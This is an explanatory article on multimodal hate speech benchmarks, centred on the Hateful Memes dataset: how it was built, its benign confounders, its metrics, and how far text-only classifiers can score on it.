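# Benchmarks for multimodal hate speech: benign confounders, realism and controlled difficulty

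## What a test of hateful image-and-text posts has to measure

Multimodal hate speech is hate speech conveyed through more than one medium, most often a picture and the words on it. To compare automatic detectors for it, researchers need benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled posts. The best known is Hateful Memes, a set of about 10,000 memes from Facebook AI. A meme, in this literature, is an image with text laid over it, usually shared as a joke. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) introduces the set with a harmless example.

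The sentence "love the way you smell today" is an insult over a photograph of a skunk and a compliment over a photograph of roses. With the text "skunks have a very particular smell", the skunk photograph becomes a plain remark about an animal. The insult comes from the combination, since neither the sentence nor the photograph is mean by itself. A classifier that receives only the text has identical input for the skunk and the roses, so it must give both the same verdict and gets one wrong. A classifier that receives only the image has the same problem with the two skunk memes.

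Kiela and colleagues call the two harmless versions benign confounders, which are copies of a hateful meme in which a minimal replacement of the image or the text removes the hate. The roses version is an image confounder, and the remark about skunks is a text confounder.

### What counts as hateful

The skunk meme is mean, but it is not hate speech. Kiela and colleagues chose it because they thought displaying real hate prominently would be distasteful. Facebook AI's public announcement, *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020), also uses sample memes that are "merely mean".

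Hateful Memes defines hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people based on their race, ethnicity, caste, nationality, immigration status, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disease or disability. An attack is violent or dehumanising speech (such as comparing people to animals), a claim that a group is inferior, or a call to exclude or segregate it. Mocking a hate crime also counts as hate speech.

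The definition has two exceptions. An attack on an individual, famous or not, falls outside it unless the attack is based on a protected characteristic. An attack on a group that itself perpetrates hate, such as a terrorist organisation, also falls outside it, but equating such an organisation with a whole ethnic group is hateful. A model therefore needs facts about the world to apply the definition, and it may misclassify a post because it lacks a fact as easily as because it fails to combine picture and words.

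Some earlier work on text sorted posts into hateful, offensive and normal. Kiela and colleagues rejected this scheme because it blurs the line between hateful and offensive and makes the decision harder to act on. As a result, a nasty meme about a private person gets the same non-hateful label as a holiday snapshot. Their definition also mirrors Facebook's community standards, so a high score means agreement with one company's policy as trained annotators applied it. A platform with different rules would need different labels.

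### Shortcuts

A benchmark with sound labels can still fail to test what its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or more realistic conditions. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons on images where the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network scores well on new images that follow the same pattern, but its performance falls to guessing when the researchers vary the positions, because it learned location instead of shape. Both rules fit the training data, so the network had no way to determine from that data which one the researchers wanted.

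Vocabulary is the obvious shortcut for a model classifying hateful memes. If words such as "black" and "white" occur mostly in hateful examples, the model can score well by counting them.

Researchers in visual question answering (VQA), where a model receives an image and a question about it and must answer the question, had met this problem some years earlier. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report that in the first large VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions that began "What sport is". For questions that began "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the picture or reading the rest of the question was right 87% of the time. This happened because people wrote the questions while looking at the images, and they rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, unless the image showed one.

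Models learned these habits. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, took 263 questions, each paired with at least 25 different images. For 56% of these questions, a standard model gave the same answer on at least half of the images. Two models that could focus on particular regions of an image did so for 42% and 40% of the questions. Repeating answers also helped the standard model's accuracy. On questions where it gave one answer for just over half the images, its average accuracy was slightly higher than on the whole set.

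One remedy is to balance the images. *Yin and Yang* (2015) did this for yes/no questions about clipart scenes, which are easy to edit, by adding a closely related scene with the opposite answer. Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to photographs and to all kinds of question. They showed workers a question, its answer, and the 24 images most similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer.

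They stress that a dataset with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers can still have answers that are predictable from the wording of the questions. The answer was "yes" for 98% of questions that began "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that began "Is the man standing". The answers therefore have to be balanced for each question separately. For the same reason, a benign confounder keeps the image or the text of a particular hateful meme, rather than being an unrelated harmless meme.

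The best of the three models, when trained on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old data and 54.2% on the balanced data. Balancing did not fully solve the problem. A model that received only the question still reached 43.0% after training on the balanced set, compared with 24.0% for always giving the most common answer. For 22% of the questions, the workers could find no suitable image, often because the alternative is rare in the world, such as a banana that is not yellow. Anyone who makes confounders for memes should expect the same difficulty.

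A second remedy is to edit the text. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews while keeping them coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. A recurrent network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on the rewritten ones, where guessing gives about 50%. Trained on both kinds, it scored above 80% on each. Words like "horror" and "romantic" had predicted the verdict only because of the genres people liked. The workers had no reason to change these words, so they appeared in both positive and negative versions and stopped being useful for prediction.

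Edits can leave detectable traces. BERT, a pretrained language model, could tell original reviews from rewritten ones 77.3% of the time. If the same were true of confounders, a model might learn to recognise the confounder instead of the absence of hate. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) identifies another weakness. Several features of a text may be legitimate evidence for its label, but workers who make minimal edits by simple patterns tend to change only a few of them, so the edited data reveal little about how the others relate to the label.

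Both of these projects changed the training data as well as the test. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, changed only the test. They proposed that the people who build a dataset should alter some of its test items by hand, in small ways that usually change the correct label. Each original and its altered versions form a contrast set, and a model's consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every item right. On a task of judging sentences about pairs of photographs, one model scored 76.4% on the original test, 61.1% on the altered items and 30.1% on consistency. The altered items were not simply harder, since human scores dropped by only 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves.

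Gardner and colleagues caution that such a test has only negative predictive power. It can show that a model has not learned the right distinction, but success on a handful of neighbours does not prove that it has. The same limit applies to benign confounders.

Recent models can also use shortcuts. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six widely used visual benchmarks and found that four leading models of 2025 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. Some of that success comes from patterns in the benchmark and some from what models learned in training. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate the two by training a text-only model on part of a test set and scoring it on the rest. This training added 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning whose questions follow templates. It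 added almost nothing on MMMU, a test of academic knowledge, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures. Knowledge from training probably matters for memes, because a general assistant has been trained on a great deal of hate speech and can guess from a caption alone what sort of picture usually goes with it.

### Four ways of keeping score

Papers on hateful memes rely on four numbers. Three of them score models and the last describes the labels.

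Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right:

accuracy = correct verdicts / all verdicts

Suppose a model gives two hateful memes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign memes scores of 0.6 and 0.2, where a higher score means "more likely hateful". If every score above 0.5 counts as hateful, only the memes scored 0.9 and 0.2 are classified correctly, so accuracy is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises accuracy to 75% without any change to the model.

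AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + half the ties) / (hateful items × benign items)

The four memes above make 2 × 2 = 4 pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Papers often multiply AUROC by 100. Kiela and colleagues recommend AUROC as the main measure and also report accuracy, which is reasonable because half of their test memes are hateful.

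AUROC also helps find shortcuts, since a model given only the text should score about 50. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) applies this check to benchmarks of unanswerable questions about images. A probe that used only the question text scored 100.00 on one existing benchmark and 48.05 on a new one designed to control for such cues.

AUROC's weakness is that it doesn't reflect how rare hate is. If a model catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones at a given threshold, 89% of its flags are correct in a balanced test. On a platform where one post in a hundred is hateful, about 7% of its flags are correct, but the AUROC is the same.

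Accuracy has the opposite problem when the classes are uneven. The test set in *Feels Bad Man* (2022), a study that includes memes from the forum 4chan, holds 750 hateful and 1,001 other memes, because most memes on social media are benign. A program that calls everything benign scores 57% there. Macro-F1 guards against this. For each class, F1 combines how many of the model's claims are right with how many members of the class it finds, and macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes:

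F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

macro-F1 = (F1 of the hateful class + F1 of the benign class) / 2

If 10 of 100 posts are hateful, a program that calls everything benign has an accuracy of 90%. Its F1 is 0.95 for the benign class and 0 for the hateful class, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.47. Most people would prefer a model that finds 6 of the 10 hateful posts and wrongly flags 12 benign ones. That model has a lower accuracy, 84%, but a higher macro-F1, 0.67.

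A model can score below chance on macro-F1 without systematically choosing the wrong label. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) put chance at 50 out of 100 on their benchmark of generated memes, and three of the six open models they tested scored lower under plain prompting. They attribute much of the open models' weakness to over-predicting harm, which sharply lowers F1 on the benign class.

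Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each call 40 of 100 memes hateful and agree on 80 of the 100. Chance alone would give an agreement of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.58. If each calls only 5 memes hateful and they agree on just one of those, they still agree on 92 of the 100, but kappa is 0.16. High raw agreement can therefore be barely better than chance when hateful memes are rare. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators.

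Kiela and colleagues report a kappa of 0.684 for Hateful Memes and call this agreement moderate. But kappa depends on the choice of items as well as on the annotators. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a kappa of 0.59 for their raw collection of image-and-text posts and 0.94 after filtering out the items without consensus.

### The design problem

None of these numbers measures whether a model combined the picture with the words. Whether a test can measure that depends on which posts it includes, and there are two ways to get them.

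The first approach is to collect posts as they occur. Such a test resembles the job a moderation system has to do, but few of its posts require combining the image and text. Suppose that 30 posts in 1,000 do. A model that ignores every picture can still score 97%, only three points below a model that combines image and text perfectly, and errors in the labels could easily obscure that gap. Sun and colleagues started with a large collection of real posts but had to generate captions for the harder combinations because these are "often missing in organic data". Real posts also mix several kinds of difficulty. A model may miss the point of a meme because it does not recognise a character from an old television programme, and Saha and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring pairs whose meaning is plain from the picture and words alone.

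The second way is to construct the cases, so that most of them require both the image and the text to judge, and each hateful one has similar but harmless versions. This lets the designer control what makes the test difficult, but the cases may not resemble what people post. *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) compared Hateful Memes with memes collected from Pinterest. Software has to extract the captions from real memes and makes mistakes in doing so, and many "memes" are screenshots of conversations or text on a plain background. A model could do well on the constructed test and still misclassify these.

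Hateful Memes falls between the two because it starts from memes that people had posted, rebuilds them with licensed photographs, and then adds the confounders.

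## Building Hateful Memes, from found memes to confounders

Facebook AI built Hateful Memes in four phases. Annotators filtered memes that people had posted on Facebook, rebuilt them with licensed photographs, rated the results for hatefulness, and made benign confounders for the hateful ones. In an imaginary example, someone shares the skunk photograph with the caption "love the way you smell today" in a Facebook group, and being mean to a person counts as hate speech.

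### Filtering the source memes

Kiela and colleagues began with more than 1 million images from public Facebook groups in the United States. They removed duplicates and images that were not memes, which left 162,000. Annotators then removed memes that were not in English and memes containing self-injury, child exploitation, nudity, calls to violence, or invitations to terrorism or human trafficking. Finally, the team removed memes that contained slurs. About 46,000 candidates remained, 28% of the 162,000.

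The team removed slurs because a slur makes the text hateful whatever the picture shows, so a model can detect such a meme from the text alone. Removing them makes the test harder, but a high score doesn't show that a model recognises slurs, which any moderation system has to do. The filter also missed some slurs. Kiela and colleagues sorted the hateful memes in the development set (the part of the data that researchers use to tune their models) by type of attack and found that 2.0% still relied on a slur.

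The definition of hate speech includes violent speech, which accounts for 9.6% of the hateful memes in the development set. But annotators discarded open calls to violence, which are among the most urgent cases for a moderator, before anyone rated them.

The choice of source also affects the content. Of the hateful memes in the development set, 47.1% attack people for their race or ethnicity and 39.3% for their religion, and a meme can do both. Facebook AI wrote in its announcement that the dataset's distribution reflects that of the original examples. Kiela and colleagues more cautiously describe their sample as "not necessarily representative", a description that is better founded because the later phases also removed memes non-randomly.

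The skunk post passes this phase easily. Its caption is in English, it contains no slur, and nothing in it breaks the other rules.

### Rebuilding the memes on licensed pictures

Kiela and colleagues did not want to release memes whose creators they could not identify, so they negotiated a licence with Getty Images, a stock photograph company, to redistribute its pictures for research. Annotators searched Getty's collection for a picture to replace each original. A replacement was acceptable only if the new meme "preserves the meaning and intent of the original meme". In Facebook AI's example, a photograph of a desert can be replaced with a similar one. If annotators found nothing suitable, they discarded the meme.

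Almost any clear photograph of a skunk would work for the skunk post, but a photograph of a badger would not, because the insult depends on an animal known for its smell.

Kiela and colleagues do not report how many memes they lost at this step. A desert or a skunk is easy to find in a stock collection, but a particular film still or cartoon character is not. The step probably favours memes with generic pictures, which is one reason the dataset differs from what people post. Saha and colleagues note that some cultural references remain.

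Annotators then rebuilt each meme with a custom tool. Software extracted a draft caption from the original, and the annotator corrected it and laid it over the new picture, copying the original as faithfully as possible. If a meme used several pictures, the tool stacked them vertically into one. It saved each result as an ordinary image and as an SVG file, in which the text remains a separate object that researchers can move or delete.

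This procedure has two advantages besides the licence. First, the tool records the caption as the annotator typed it, so models receive the exact words along with the picture. If the software misreads a letter in "smell", the annotator fixes it, so the error doesn't cause a model to fail on the skunk meme. Second, every meme comes from the same tool and picture collection. In a set of found memes, hateful posts might come from one website with its own typeface or watermark, and a model could learn to recognise the website.

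Reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, pointed out that results from the paper by Kiela and colleagues might not carry over to real memes because a single tool made all the test items. They also noted that Getty's pictures might differ from the ones people use.

Descriptions of the dataset are often unclear about this phase. *MARMOT* (2021), a paper on a model for combining images and text, describes most of the memes as found on Facebook. The captions and the ideas behind them did come from there, but the pictures are from Getty.

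### The annotators and their time

Kiela and colleagues hired annotators from a specialist company instead of using a crowdsourcing website. The annotators had four hours of training in recognising hate speech under the project's definition, then three pilot rounds in which they classified memes and received feedback. The same pool of people worked on every phase, but nobody rated a meme they had rebuilt. According to Facebook AI's *The Hateful Memes Challenge README*, which accompanies the data, the annotators were not Facebook's own and did not apply its hate speech policy, although the project's definition resembles the company's published standards.

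The work took an average of 27 minutes per final meme, or 4,500 hours for 10,000 memes, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person. The average presumably includes time spent on memes that annotators later discarded.

Labelling alone is much cheaper. Three trained native speakers annotated the 5,000 Arabic memes in the *AHA-Memes* benchmark (2026) for about $4,000, or 80 cents a meme. At that price, 27 minutes of work per meme would pay less than $2 an hour. The comparison is rough, since the projects differ in language and pay, but it suggests that much of the cost of Hateful Memes came from searching for pictures, rebuilding memes and making confounders.

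The cost limits the size of the dataset, and another of the NeurIPS reviewers worried that researchers would rank their models on a test of only 1,000 memes. For a model with 65% accuracy, the standard error on 1,000 memes is the square root of 0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000, or about 1.5 percentage points. Its measured accuracy could be three points too high or too low, so a small difference between two models on this test is weak evidence that one is better.

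### Rating the rebuilt memes

Annotators rated each rebuilt meme as 1 (definitely hateful), 2 (not sure) or 3 (definitely not hateful). Kiela and colleagues preferred three options to two because the middle one helps reveal borderline cases. When the ratings mostly agreed, the majority decided the label. When they clashed, for example with two votes of 1 and one vote of 3, experienced hate speech annotators examined the meme. If these experts also disagreed, the team discarded it.

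The number of ratings per meme is uncertain. Kiela and colleagues write that three different annotators rated each meme, but they report three annotations per meme in one version of the paper and five in another. Their example of conflicting ratings has three votes.

Discarding the memes that divided the experts makes the labels more reliable, though some errors remained in the training data. It also makes the benchmark easier than a moderator's work, because a moderator has to decide the ambiguous cases too.

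If all the ratings of the skunk meme are 1, it gets the label "hateful" and moves on to the last phase, which only hateful memes enter.

### Making the confounders

For each meme labeled hateful, annotators tried to make one confounder of each kind, using what Kiela and colleagues call a "minimum replacement" of the image or the text.

For the skunk meme, an annotator looks for a new picture, such as the roses, to make one confounder, and writes a new caption, such as "skunks have a very particular smell", to make the other. The hateful meme and its two confounders form a triplet.

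The "minimum" requirement is applied loosely in practice. Kiela and colleagues' other illustration shows a tumbleweed in an empty landscape with the caption "look how many people love you". Its text confounder changes only "love" to "hate", so the empty landscape now means that nobody hates the reader. The two skunk captions, by contrast, share only the word "smell". Miyanishi and Nguyen (2023), in *Causal Intersectionality and Dual Form of Gradient Descent for Multimodal Analysis*, use their own, closer version, "love the way skunks smell", which keeps four of the original six words. The closer the new caption is to the old one, the less a model can learn from differences in wording that are unrelated to the insult.

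Pictures allow less precision than text because one detail in a photograph is harder to change than one word in a sentence. Annotators could choose a similar picture, but they still replaced the whole photograph, so the roses differ from the skunk in colour, background and much else besides the smell.

The names of the two kinds of confounder also vary between papers. Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020), in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, call a pair with the same image and different text an image confounder, and a pair with the same text and different images a text confounder. Kiela and colleagues use the terms the other way round. Lippe and colleagues report that their models did especially badly on text confounders, by which they mean memes like the roses, in which the picture changed.

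### What a failed replacement reveals

Trying to make confounders also shows annotators which memes are unimodal hate, meaning that the text or the picture is hateful by itself. If the caption were "you stink", the meme would be insulting with any picture, so the hate would be in the text. Similarly, if no new caption can make a meme harmless, its picture must be hateful by itself.

If an annotator can make a meme harmless by replacing only the image and also by replacing only the text, then neither the words nor the picture is hateful alone, provided both benign labels are right. Kiela and colleagues describe in detail how the rebuilt memes were rated but mention no similar round of ratings for the confounders, so the benign labels seem to rest on the judgement of the people who made them.

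Failing to find a benign confounder is weaker evidence than finding one, particularly for images. An annotator can write any caption, so if none makes the meme benign, the picture is very probably hateful on its own. But a replacement picture has to come from Getty's collection, and Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable one may exist, or be imaginable, without anyone having found it. Some memes in the unimodal group may therefore need both picture and words to be hateful.

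The Hateful Memes paper reports that almost all the unimodal hate in its data was in the text. But hate counted as text-only when annotators failed to find a new picture that made the meme benign, which is the less reliable of the two signs. If they sometimes missed a picture that would have worked, the dataset overstates how much hate lies in the text alone.

Independent evidence suggests the finding is broadly right. In *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021), trained annotators relabelled 5,000 tweets that combined text and images, and judged directly where the hate was instead of inferring it from failed replacements. Of the 2,329 tweets they found hateful, 37.5% were hateful through the text alone, 1.1% through the image alone, and 61.4% only through both together. The researchers selected half of the tweets by searching for 17 terms, which probably increased the share of hate in the text,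 but the gap between 874 text-only tweets and 25 image-only tweets is too wide for that to explain it fully.

### The five types of meme

The four phases produce five types of meme. In the table below, the skunk example stands in for hateful content.

| Type | How it arises | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal hate | Rated hateful; annotators could make both kinds of confounder | Skunk, "love the way you smell today" | Hateful |
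| Unimodal hate | Rated hateful; the text or the image is hateful by itself | Skunk, "you stink" | Hateful |
| Image confounder | The picture of a hateful meme replaced | Roses, "love the way you smell today" | Benign |
| Text confounder | The text of a hateful meme replaced | Skunk, "skunks have a very particular smell" | Benign |
| Random benign | A harmless meme that is not a confounder | Sleepy cat, "Monday again" | Benign |

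Telling the first two types apart requires both confounders. "You stink" has an obvious text confounder, since any friendly caption removes the insult, but it has no image confounder.

After a final round of filtering to remove "low-quality examples", Kiela and colleagues had exactly 10,000 memes. A NeurIPS reviewer asked what this filtering involved, but the final paper still does not explain it.

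Facebook AI planned to use 5% of the memes for development, 10% for testing and the rest for training. The development and test sets were to contain 40% multimodal hate, 10% unimodal hate, 20% benign image confounders, 20% benign text confounders and 10% random benign memes. For the competition that followed, Facebook AI added "unseen" development and test sets so that entrants would be tested on memes they had not already studied. The original two became the "seen" sets.

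The counts below for the training set and two test sets come from Kiela and colleagues' 2021 report on the competition, and those for the development sets from Lippe and colleagues.

| Set | Memes | Multimodal hate | Unimodal hate | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,500 | 1,100 | 1,919 | 5,481 |
| Seen development | 500 | 200 | 50 | 250: 200 confounders, 50 random |
| Seen test | 1,000 | 380 | 110 | 510: 190 image confounders, 190 text confounders, 130 random |
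| Unseen development | 540 | 200 | 0 | 340, all confounders |
| Unseen test | 2,000 | 750 | 0 | 1,250: 625 image confounders, 625 text confounders |

The rows add up to 12,540, but the dataset contains 12,140 different memes because the unseen development set reuses 400 from the seen one. The unseen set also adds 140 new confounders, chosen because VisualBERT, an early vision-language model, misclassified them.

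The seen test set was close to the plan, with 38% multimodal hate instead of 40%. Lippe and colleagues' figures for the seen sets match the planned percentages exactly, so they may be the plan rather than actual counts. Their figures for the training set, 1,300 multimodal and 1,750 unimodal hateful memes, also differ from the competition report's, but both sources put the hateful share at about 36%.

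The sets differ most in the kind of hate they contain. In the training set, 64% of the hateful memes are unimodal, compared with 22% in the seen test set and none in the unseen test set. A model therefore trains mostly on hate that it can detect from the words alone, but most or all of the hate in the tests depends on the combination of words and image. Kiela and colleagues intended the dataset for adapting and testing models already trained on much larger collections of images and text, so they did not expect the training set to teach the skill from scratch. Still, the mixture rewards a model during training for attending to the caption.

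### Where the triplets ended up

Each multimodal hateful meme has, by definition, a confounder of each kind, so the 380 in the seen test set should come with 760 confounders. That set has only 380. The other half are probably in the training set, where Lippe and colleagues count 3,200 confounders for 1,300 multimodal hateful memes. Their figures for the training set and both seen sets add up to 1,900 multimodal hateful memes and 3,800 confounders, exactly two per meme. The skunk meme could therefore be in the test set with the roses, while the remark about skunks is in the training set.

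If 3,800 of the 10,000 memes are confounders, then about 6,200 are rebuilt versions of memes that people had posted, or 13% of the 46,000 candidates. The other 87% were excluded because annotators found no picture, the experts disagreed, or the team filtered them out or did not need them. Kiela and colleagues do not say how many were excluded for each reason.

The released files do not show which memes belong together. Each entry has three fields: the text, the location of the image file, and the label, which is 1 for hateful and 0 for benign. The skunk triplet would appear as three entries labeled 1, 0 and 0, with no field giving their types or linking them.

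Connections between the memes have to be reconstructed from repeated images and captions. In *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech*, Zhong (2020) compared the captions directly and matched the images with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when only small parts of a picture change. He used the hash because overlaid captions make copies of the same photograph differ. Across the training and development sets, 30.7% of the memes had a repeated image, 38.4% had repeated text, and 45.4% had neither.

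The percentages for repeated images and repeated texts add up to 69.1%, but only 54.6% of the memes share at least one element, since 45.4% share nothing. The 14.5% difference must be memes that were counted twice because they share their image with one meme and their text with another, as the hateful meme in a triplet does. Their share is close to the 13% of the training set that Kiela and colleagues count as multimodal hate.

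The result of such a search depends on which sets it covers. Miyanishi and Nguyen searched only the seen development set, where they matched 162 hateful memes with 78 image confounders and 84 text confounders. Most of the hateful memes had only one of the two. To complete the triplets, they combined the hateful meme's text with three randomly chosen images, or its image with three randomly chosen texts. These are poorer controls than the ones annotators chose, because nobody looked for the smallest change that removes the hate or checked that the new combination was harmless.

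Saha and colleagues used 1,050 pairs from Hateful Memes in which the caption stays the same and a different picture changes the label. These pairs let them test whether a model responds to a change of picture. To test changes of wording, they relied on the generated memes in their own benchmark.

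## What the confounders rule out and what they leave possible

Kiela and colleagues argue that, because of the confounders, any system that solves Hateful Memes "has to be multimodal", since using only the text or only the image leads to poor performance. They also write that only models capable of sophisticated multimodal reasoning should be able to solve it. The second claim is much stronger, because a model can use both the picture and the words without considering them together, for example by judging each one separately and adding up the results.

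### The ceiling for a text-only classifier

A text-only classifier always gets either the skunk meme or the roses meme wrong, because they share a caption. The seen test set has 190 image confounders among its 1,000 memes. If each shares its text with a different hateful meme in the set, a perfect text-only classifier makes 190 errors:

accuracy = (1,000 − 190) / 1,000 = 81%

The unseen test set has 625 image confounders among its 2,000 memes, so a classifier that sees only the captions can get at most 1,375 right, or 68.75%. Always answering "not hateful" scores 62.5%, only about six points lower.

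These figures are calculations from the published counts, as are the AUROC ceilings, which depend on whether the classifier gives graded scores or only a yes or no. Suppose a yes/no classifier flags all 490 hateful memes in the seen test set and, unavoidably, the 190 image confounders. Every hateful meme then ties with each of those confounders, which makes 490 × 190 = 93,100 ties. The set has 490 × 510 = 249,900 pairs of a hateful and a benign meme, and a tie counts as half:

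AUROC = 1 − (93,100 / 2) / 249,900 = 0.81

The same calculation gives 0.75 on the unseen set.

The classifier can do better with graded scores. It can rank the 300 hateful memes with unshared text at the top, the memes with shared text in the middle and the other benign memes at the bottom. It then makes errors only in the 190 × 190 = 36,100 comparisons between hateful memes and confounders with shared text. Ranking one shared text above another puts a hateful meme ahead of a confounder but also a confounder ahead of a hateful meme, so the classifier always gets half credit for these comparisons. This limits its AUROC to 0.93 on the seen set and 0.79 on the unseen set.

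To reach any of these ceilings, a text-only classifier would have to flag "love the way you smell today", a harmless sentence, without seeing that the benchmark pairs it with a picture of a skunk. If all unimodal hate is in the text, a classifier that flagged only captions that are hateful on their own would catch the 110 unimodal hateful memes in the seen test set, miss the other 380 and score 62.0%. The table compares these cases with the text-only BERT model that Kiela and colleagues tested. BERT's scores on the unseen test set come from their 2021 report on the competition.

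| Text-only classifier | Seen: accuracy | Seen: AUROC | Unseen: accuracy | Unseen: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not hateful" | 51.0% | 0.50 | 62.5% | 0.50 |
| Flags only text that is hateful by itself | 62.0% | 0.61 | 62.5% | 0.50 |
| Ceiling with yes/no verdicts | 81.0% | 0.81 | 68.75% | 0.75 |
| Ceiling with graded scores | 81.0% | 0.93 | 68.75% | 0.79 |
| BERT (measured) | 62.8% | 0.69 | 63.6% | 0.63 |

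BERT's accuracy is close to that of the classifier that judges captions on their merits, but its AUROC is higher on both sets. The unseen result is more surprising because that set contains no unimodal hate, so a text-only model might be expected to do no better than chance. Image confounders have the same captions as hateful memes, so BERT should rank the hateful meme higher in only about half of those pairs. Image confounders make up half of the benign memes in the unseen set. To reach an AUROC of 0.63 overall, BERT must therefore rank hateful memes above text confounders about 75% of the time.

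Das, Wahi and Li (2020) offer a likely reason in *Detecting Hate Speech in multi-modal Memes*. They noticed that annotators had made most of the hateful memes benign by writing a caption that describes the picture. "Skunks have a very particular smell" is close to such a description. A model can learn from the text alone that descriptive sentences are usually benign and that remarks addressed to "you" are riskier. That would also explain why the models of Lippe and colleagues had trouble with memes like the roses, which keep the hateful meme's text. Those models did quite well when the text had changed, so the team repeated only the memes with unchanged text more often in training.

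The ceilings also depend on each image confounder's hateful partner being in the same set. If the partner is in the training set instead, a text-only classifier can label the confounder correctly, and the ceiling rises. According to the plan, the seen development set should contain 100 image confounders, and Miyanishi and Nguyen matched 78 with a hateful meme in the same set. If 78% of the image confounders in the seen test set also have their partners there, a perfect text-only classifier makes about 148 errors instead of 190, and the accuracy ceiling is 85%.

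This affects the comparison with people. Annotators trained in the hate speech definition, but without expert experience, reached 84.7% on the seen test set, which is above 81% and just below 85%. The score alone hardly proves that they used the pictures, though they almost certainly did.

### What the 2020 models scored

Kiela and colleagues tested models that received only the picture, only the text, or both. The scores below are for the seen test set, averaged over three training runs.

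| Model | What it does | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-Grid | Classifies the picture as a whole | 52.7% | 0.537 |
| Image-Region | Classifies the objects detected in the picture | 52.4% | 0.577 |
| Text BERT | Classifies the text | 62.8% | 0.690 |
| Late Fusion | Averages a picture score and a text score | 63.2% | 0.693 |
| Concat BERT | Joins picture and text features, then applies a small network | 61.5% | 0.678 |
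| VisualBERT COCO | Processes words and picture regions together throughout, after pretraining on captioned photographs | 69.5% | 0.754 |

The picture-only models barely beat guessing, as one would expect if nearly all the unimodal hate is in the text. Averaging BERT's score with a picture model's score gave almost no improvement over BERT alone. Concat BERT can in principle learn how pictures and words combine, but it did slightly worse than averaging the scores. Only the models that combine pictures and words from an early stage did clearly better.

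Papers also quote a second set of numbers. For example, *Detecting and Understanding Hateful Contents in Memes Through Captioning and Visual Question-Answering* (2025) gives Text BERT 59.2% and 0.651. The choice of baseline can account for several points, so comparisons between a new model and a baseline are worth checking at the source.

VisualBERT's accuracy of 69.5% and AUROC of 0.754 are well below the text-only ceilings for the seen test set, so these scores don't by themselves prove that the model used the pictures. Lippe and colleagues' best system, an ensemble of UNITER models, reached an AUROC of 0.805 on the unseen set, narrowly above the text-only ceiling of 0.79. If the assumption about partners holds for that set, no text-only system could have reached that score.

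Later studies disagree about how well text or images alone predict whether a meme is hateful. *ICYM2I* (2025), which studies how missing data distort estimates of what each input contributes, reports AUROCs on Hateful Memes of 0.71 for text, 0.57 for images and 0.72 for both together. *Towards a Robust Framework for Multimodal Hate Detection* (2025) found that text and image embeddings stayed below 0.62, and concluded that capturing relationships between picture and text is crucial for this dataset. That may be right, but weak features would also produce low scores.

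"Image-only" is also a doubtful label for newer models. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), a picture-only version of CLIP beat the text-only version by 12 to 17 points on each of three measures, probably because CLIP can recognize the caption printed on the meme. Such a model receives both inputs, so neither its score nor the corresponding ceiling describes what the picture contributes alone.

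### Why a triplet does not force interaction

Late Fusion is an example of an additive model. Such a model gives the text a score that doesn't depend on the picture, gives the picture a score that doesn't depend on the text, and adds the two:

score(text, image) = a(text) + b(image)

An additive model scores the text and the image separately and flags the meme if the total is above a threshold. It misses the skunk joke because neither score captures what the sentence means when it appears over a skunk. An interactive model is any model whose score cannot be split into a text score plus an image score.

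An additive model can still classify a triplet perfectly. For example, it can assign 1 to "love the way you smell today", 0 to the remark about skunks, 1 to the skunk photograph and 0 to the roses, with a threshold of 1.5.

| | Skunk (1) | Roses (0) |
|---|---|---|
| "Love the way you smell today" (1) | 2: flagged | 1: benign |
| "Skunks have a very particular smell" (0) | 1: benign | 0: benign |

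The model correctly classifies all three members of the triplet, as well as the fourth combination, the remark about skunks over the roses, which isn't in the triplet. It has learned that the sentence and the animal are each weak evidence of hate, and that the two together are enough to label a meme hateful.

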